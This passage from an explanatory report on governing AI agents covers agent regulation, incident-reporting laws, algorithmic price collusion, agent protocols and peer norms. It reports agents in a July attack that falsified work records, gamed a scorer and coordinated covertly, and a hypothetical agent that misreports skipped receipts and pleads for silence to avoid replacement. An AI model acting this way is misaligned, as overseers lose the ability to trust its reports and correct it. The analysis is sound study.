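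The July amendments partly remedy this by putting the EU's AI Office in charge of many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and by letting it order companies to keep data and explain their systems. If both linen agents came from one such developer, the AI Office could obtain both records, but its purpose would be to enforce the Act, not to help the hotel get its money back.

### Guidance for organisations that use agents

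Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to do four things, which for the hotel might mean the following:

1. *Limit the risks in advance.* The agent can buy only linen, and can't spend more than $10,000 on an order.
2. *Make people accountable.* A named manager approves unusual orders, and the hotel checks that the manager isn't approving everything out of habit.
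3. *Use technical controls.* The hotel tests the agent before giving it money to spend, and monitors it afterwards.
4. *Help users act responsibly.* Staff learn what the agent can do and when to step in.

These steps would help with an agent that overspends or a manager who stops paying attention, but they would not have prevented the polyester delivery, because the order was within the limit and looked normal. The framework is also voluntary, and the hotel can't use it to control the supplier's agent.

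In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for AI agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another part of NIST proposed a project on adapting existing identity systems to agents, so that a company can tell which agent is acting and what it has permission to do. This work could make it harder to impersonate the supplier's agent, but it would not show whether the real agent was describing its sheets honestly. Companies don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires it.

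### Reporting serious incidents

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours.

These laws concern disasters, so nobody would have to report the polyester sheets. California's law covers four kinds of incident:

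- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

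A *catastrophic risk* is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One such kind is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much these definitions leave out. No person was directing the agents, but the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is the closest fit, because some agents falsified records of their work. The attack happened during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. But a lawyer could argue that fooling an automated scorer doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

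SB 53 has two provisions that suit such cases better. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and members of the public can also report incidents. A company that notices strange agents on its servers can therefore report them, but the report will be of limited use if nobody can work out whose agents they were.

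### Is it illegal for algorithms to keep prices high?

Suppose the sheets were fine, but the hotel paid $22 per sheet because several suppliers' pricing programs had learned not to undercut each other, as programs have done in experiments. Whether this is illegal depends mostly on how the prices became high.

If the suppliers' managers agree to fix prices, they break the law whether or not they use software to do it. In 2015 the US Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins, who pleaded guilty to agreeing with other online poster sellers to coordinate their prices using algorithms.

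The law is less settled when competitors use the same pricing service. The Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and received rent recommendations based on each other's information. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and would train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same software, which did not pool their confidential data.

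Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also made it easier to start a lawsuit. If several linen suppliers used the same language model to set prices from competitors' data, the model might count as a shared algorithm, but a hotel suing them would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

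If each program learns by itself to keep prices high, there is usually no violation, even though the hotel pays the same $22 it would pay if the companies had agreed on the price. The main US and EU rules against price-fixing apply only when companies agree or coordinate in some way. A business may watch its competitors' prices and respond to them, and courts have been reluctant to punish this because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition.

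Language-model agents could change this because they can talk to each other. Suppose one supplier's agent writes to another's, "Let's both stay above $20", and the other agrees. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compared a pricing algorithm to an employee under a company's direction or control, and said the company is liable for what the algorithm does. On that view, the two suppliers have probably made an illegal agreement without anyone at either company knowing. US courts have yet to settle this. Contract law already treats an agent's promise as its user's, so it would be odd if a company could disown the deals its agent made with competitors.

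In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed instead that regulators ban certain kinds of pricing program, such as those that punish a competitor for cutting prices, and test programs to see whether they are of a banned kind. This would cover silent collusion too. But a price cut that follows a competitor's may be a punishment or just a way to keep customers, and a test would have to distinguish the two without discouraging price cuts.

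### How agents find and message each other

Agents from different companies also need a common way to communicate. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol for this purpose in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, took it over that June. With this protocol, the linen deal would go roughly as follows:

1. The supplier publishes an *agent card*, a short file in a standard format, at a predictable place on its website.
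2. The hotel's agent reads the card and checks whether the supplier's agent can do what it needs.
3. It proves that it has permission to connect, using one of the methods on the card.
4. It sends a message asking for 400 sheets. The supplier's agent can reply directly or open a *task*, which has its own number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
5. The agents exchange further messages under that number until the task ends.

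The card gives the agent's name, a description, its version and the address for messages. It can name the company that provides the agent. It lists the agent's skills, the formats it accepts, and how other agents must identify themselves. The supplier can sign the card so the hotel's agent can check that nobody has altered it.

Without the protocol, every pair of companies would need their own way to connect their agents. The protocol also keeps business secrets safe, because neither agent has to reveal its memory, tools or instructions. But the supplier writes the card that describes its agent. If the card lists "supplies cotton sheets" as a skill, the protocol doesn't check whether the sheets are cotton. The two agents can also misunderstand each other even when both follow all the protocol's rules.

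### What else would agents need?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need shared systems around them even if each one is made to behave well, much as online shopping needed secure connections and ways to check a website's identity. It proposes tools for tracing actions to people, shaping how agents interact, and dealing with harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by some of the same researchers, had already suggested agent identifiers and activity logs.

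| Proposal | How it could help the hotel | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier, linked to a person or company | The hotel knows whom to ask for a refund | The supplier may be dishonest or have no money |
| Certificate from an independent tester | The hotel knows that the agent passed certain tests | The supplier may have changed the model since |
| Activity record | A court can see what the agents said and did | The agents may have misunderstood each other, or recorded something false |
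| Route for reporting problems to people | The supplier hears about the fault before it sends more polyester | Somebody still has to read the report and act on it |
| Rollback, which reverses an action | The payment goes back to the hotel | Nobody can undo a delivery, or a secret that an agent has revealed |

An identifier could be a number that an agent shows in every deal, linked to a record of the agent's owner, model and past incidents. It would help most with anonymous accounts. In the Hugging Face attack, the company could have learned much sooner that the agents were OpenAI's if they had shown identifiers, though they seem unlikely to have done so during a break-in. Identifiers could work better if an AI company's own network attached them to outgoing traffic, so that an agent couldn't leave them out.

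A system for reporting problems needs to work for agents as well as people. A standard contact address for every agent's owner would have given the agents in the July incident someone to tell, but it would also attract false alarms. If one report in 100 were genuine and each report took five minutes to check, staff would spend more than eight hours checking reports for every real problem they found, so an operator would probably need software to sort the reports first.

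### Cost, privacy and evasion

Cost is the usual objection to keeping records, and most of it comes from protecting the records, searching them and having people read them. Storing text costs very little. If the roughly 1,300 records from the Hugging Face incident averaged a million tokens each, they would take up about five gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A small hotel can't afford the staff that a large AI company can, so it makes sense to put more of the duties on the companies that build agents and run marketplaces. The EU already does something similar by allowing simpler paperwork for businesses with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in annual turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

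Privacy is a more serious objection, since each company's record may contain its bargaining limits. But the companies could make their records verifiable without sharing them with each other. When the deal closes, each could calculate a short code from its record and a secret random number, and send the other only the code. If they later disagreed, each would show its record and random number to a judge, who would recalculate the code. If the hotel had changed even one word of its record, the new code wouldn't match the one it sent. Like a tamper-evident log, this would detect only later changes.

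Identifiers create a privacy problem, because a permanent number would let sellers track a person's agent from shop to shop. They could instead work like car number plates, which anyone can see but only certain authorities can use to look up the owner. An agent could also use a different number with each seller, though sellers would then find it harder to check its past conduct. A lookup service could still leak data, and some governments would be tempted to use it for surveillance.

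The hardest objection to answer is that dishonest people will ignore voluntary standards. One reply is that honest agents can refuse to deal with anyone who does. But that may cost them money. Suppose a reliable, identified supplier charges the hotel $7,200, while an anonymous one charges $6,000 and may disappear with the payment. If it does, the hotel has to buy the sheets again for $7,200. When *f* is the chance of being cheated, the anonymous supplier costs

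6,000 + 7,200*f*

on average. This is less than $7,200 as long as *f* is below one in six, so a hotel that cared only about average cost would take a considerable risk to save money. Marketplaces and payment companies can do more than individual buyers, because they can require identification from every seller at once. Lawmakers can also turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty, and a court may treat a company's failure to follow a common standard as evidence of carelessness.

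None of this stops two agents that are both trying to avoid detection. The agents in the July incident did not need Agent2Agent, because they could leave messages for each other in a system that OpenAI had built for something else. Standards can make ordinary interactions between agents easier to trace, but preventing secret ones still depends on the company that runs the agents, which controls what they can connect to and can monitor what they do.

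## Should machines trust and care for each other as people do?

Companies that build models can also train them to treat other agents in a particular way, but first they have to decide what that way should be.

Suppose a company uses two agents for its accounts. The receipts agent has instructions to open all 2,000 of the year's expense receipts and check the amounts. The tax agent uses the results to prepare the tax return. In their shared log, the tax agent sees that the receipts agent opened only 200 receipts and marked the other 1,800 as checked. When it asks why, the receipts agent replies, "I ran out of time. Please don't tell anyone, or they'll replace me."

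### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Claude takes instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Another agent in the conversation is normally a non-principal, even if it is another instance of Claude negotiating for somebody else. Claude should treat a non-principal's instructions as information rather than commands. So the tax agent should consider the receipts agent's request for silence, but it has no duty to stay silent.

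An agent can sometimes be a principal. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and they should normally follow its instructions. The directing instance should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions. An operator gets less benefit of the doubt the more harm its instructions could do, so the request for silence would be suspect even if the receipts agent were in charge.

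Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, and lets it treat hostile ones with suspicion. Claude's concern for people's wellbeing doesn't depend on their courtesy. When Claude negotiates against a person, it should still be honest and considerate towards them, though it doesn't represent their interests.

Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, so the tax agent couldn't cover for its peer if a manager asked about the receipts. Claude may keep some things to itself, so honesty alone doesn't require the tax agent to speak first, but helpfulness probably does. Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, and a company would surely want to hear about 1,800 unopened receipts. Anthropic also asks Claude to report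 "rogue" behaviour by any AI system, including itself, to its principals without being asked. It is debatable whether skipping receipts is serious enough to count as rogue.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, whose October 29, 2026 version has five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care here means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. It could extend to another agent only if an agent can count as one of those affected.

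OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The 2025 version gave no authority by default to text that reaches a model through tools, files or quotations, which is how messages from other machines often arrive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged.

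The new version has a section on oversight. As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI's GPT models should support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to understand, and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. The false entries in the log would be such evidence. The models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. They should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. That rule would have applied to the agents that attacked a real company during a test in July.

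Both companies would therefore probably want the tax agent to tell someone, but their methods differ. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. OpenAI relies more on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has widened, because the company cut back its guidance on kindness and loving humanity and classed it as style.

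Neither document describes what models actually do. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI admitting that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The agents in the July incident ran on OpenAI's models, and none of them reported the incident to a person.

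### Act as a decent person would

Claude learned from human writing, so Askell and Carlsmith expect it to reason with human concepts by default. They also think some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Anthropic wants Claude to bring the same values and judgement to other AI systems that it would bring to people in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences.

The best argument for this is that training a model in one behaviour can change others. Askell and Carlsmith report that training on even quite narrow behaviour often changes a model's wider understanding of what it is. In their example, a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to treat every other agent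 with contempt might become colder towards people. Human norms also make agents easier to judge, because a manager already knows how an honest colleague behaves and can recognise when an agent falls short.

An honest colleague would probably urge the receipts agent to own up, and tell the manager if it didn't. But many people admire someone who covers for a friend, and children learn early not to tell tales. Models learn from stories about both kinds of people, and imitation of such stories is one possible explanation of peer-preservation. Telling a model to act as a person would is therefore not enough unless it also knows which kind of person to follow. Anthropic provides this guidance by ranking human oversight above the rest of Claude's ethics. Waiting for an agent to confess also carries a risk that waiting for an office colleague usually doesn't, because an agent can alter a log in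 seconds.

### Use norms that fit machines

Some human norms exist because of human limitations. People hesitate to report a colleague partly because they can't be sure what happened, and partly because the report could end the colleague's career. These reasons apply less to the receipts agent. It has no salary, its owner can restart it, and the log shows exactly which receipts it opened.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes developing game theory for advanced AI agents, which differ from the players it traditionally studies. For example, one agent may be able to simulate another or face a copy of itself. Chen's case for calibrated trust also suggests that machines need not trust as people do, because it bases trust on evidence rather than loyalty. Even Askell and Carlsmith depart from human norms on honesty, because Claude talks to so many people that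 a seemingly harmless lie in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

On this view, the tax agent should report the problem immediately, attach the log and not dwell on blame. It should also warn that other copies of the receipts agent may have taken the same shortcut. If 50 companies use that agent with similar instructions and deadlines, many of them may have false entries in their accounts.

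However, the similarity that makes this warning useful also makes silence more likely to be unanimous. Suppose 20 agents notice the false entries, and each has a 5% chance of reporting them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If they are copies that always decide alike, it is still only 5%. Groups of people often depend on one unusual member who speaks up, and a group of copies may not have one. As with monitors, using different models would reduce this risk. People who design norms for machines also have far less experience to draw on than they do with human norms.

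### Be loyal to the people you work for

Newsroom America quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes a stronger view, arguing that robots are tools their owners are responsible for, and that people shouldn't build machines they would have obligations to.

Loyalty matters most where one agent checks another. A company can use an auditor only if she is on its side. Even a mild attachment to the people whose books she checks makes her reports less useful, and the company can't tell which reports it has affected. The same applies to the tax agent. Solidarity with the receipts agent would be a fault, however kind it looked, because a loyal tax agent would tell the company at once what it found.

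This advice changes if the company benefits from silence. Suppose the tax agent's peer is instead a supplier's sales agent, which reveals the lowest price its owner would accept and then asks the company's agent not to mention it. An agent loyal only to the company would agree and use the price to bargain. Its loyalty would protect the misbehaving sales agent as effectively as solidarity with that agent would. Developers can avoid this only by giving agents duties to outsiders as well, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

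Loyalty is also a poor guide if the principal is dishonest. The company's owner may have told the receipts agent to skip the receipts to cheat on tax, in which case reporting it to the owner would achieve nothing. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting people's misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. The tax agent could still openly refuse to prepare the return, which Askell and Carlsmith compare to conscientious objection.

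### Cooperate for everyone's benefit

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argue that many of humanity's most important problems are problems of cooperation. They want researchers to build AI systems that are better at understanding others, communicating, making commitments and supporting institutions, such as rules, that help groups cooperate.

Their case is strongest where loyal agents produce a result nobody wanted, as in the vaccine example. Agents that could propose and keep to a shared limit might have prevented that shortage.

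Staying silent about the receipts would also be cooperation, but only between two agents, and it would harm other people. An agent that considered everyone affected would disclose the problem. It might also suggest a better rule, such as letting agents admit they ran out of time without being replaced by their owners. Aviation has a similar rule. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Such a rule would address the cause of the receipts problem, because the agent hid its shortcut after predicting a penalty for admitting it.

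Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can harm people it leaves out and undermine useful competition. Someone also has to decide what benefits everyone. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The agents in July had their own idea of the common good, and some took risks for it, but it covered only the other agents on the board.

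All these views support disclosure in the original case, so a developer couldn't tell from that case alone which of them a model had learned. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the Model Spec's new examples, that several principles would support the answers to many of them. The leaked price would be a better test, because loyalty favors keeping quiet and concern for everyone affected probably doesn't.

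### Can an agent care about peers without caring less about people?

Suppose silence saves the receipts agent from a loss of *g* and causes outsiders a loss of *L*. If the tax agent gives its peer's interests a weight of *w*ₚ and outsiders' interests a weight of *w*ₒ, and counts nothing else, it keeps quiet when

*w*ₚ × *g* > *w*ₒ × *L*

When *L* is ten times *g*, this happens only if the agent cares more than ten times as much about a peer as about an outsider. An agent can therefore have some concern for peers and still disclose, and a developer could reduce the danger by strengthening the agent's concern for outsiders instead of weakening its concern for peers.

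Developers can't set these weights separately in a language model. In the LessWrong replication of the peer-preservation research, models protected a human employee about as much as an AI peer, which suggests that one tendency may produce both behaviors. If so, training a model not to care what happens to its peers could also make it care less about people. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect on trust, where training a model on documents about human users also changed what it expected from AI agents.

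The July incident suggests that concern can also be selective, since the group dropped a plan that might manipulate one person but kept breaking into a company where people worked. Researchers could study this by training a model to report its peers' misconduct, then checking whether it had become less willing to warn a stranger about danger. If it hadn't, developers would have less reason to fear that stricter rules about peers would make models callous.

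### Would moral status change the answer?

Something has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake. Askell and Carlsmith write that they are uncertain whether Claude has moral status, and that Anthropic cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's sake. Fortune (2026) calls this an unusual public stance that sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Since November 12, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the ban is for extreme cruelty by users and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The ban therefore doesn't settle how agents should treat each other.

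Goa also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious, and that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance at 15% in 2025. The model's own figure is weak evidence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

Even if the receipts agent certainly had moral status, the tax agent should still report its 1,800 false entries, just as a colleague should report a human bookkeeper's, although the bookkeeper has full moral status. Moral status would matter more to what the company did next. If replacing the receipts agent would seriously harm it, the company would have a reason to give it more time or a second chance instead, and the tax agent would have a reason to mention the tight deadline in its report.

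How serious the harm is could depend on whether the model or each instance has moral status. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. If the model has moral status, this makes retirement much less final. If each instance does, stored weights don't help an instance whose memory is gone, and a great many instances end every day during ordinary work.

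Copying creates a further problem, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If each copy's interests counted as much as a person's, someone could change which action was right just by starting more copies. In the formula above, a thousand copies that each stood to lose *g* could outweigh a large loss to people. A developer who wanted agents to consider each other's interests would first have to decide how to count copies.

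Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) conclude in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* that there is a moderately strong tension between the two. Surveillance, constraint and alteration are ordinary safety measures for AI systems but would raise serious ethical questions if done to people. Long and colleagues recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare. Letting agents admit mistakes without penalty might be one, since people would hear about problems sooner and agents would have less to lose by being honest.

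The tax agent is also poorly equipped to judge how its peer should be treated. It has little better evidence than people do about whether the receipts agent feels anything, and a system that feels nothing could still plead not to be replaced. If such pleas justified secrecy, any agent could escape oversight by writing one. An agent can instead object openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the peer-preservation tests, so that people can consider its argument and still know what happened to the receipts.
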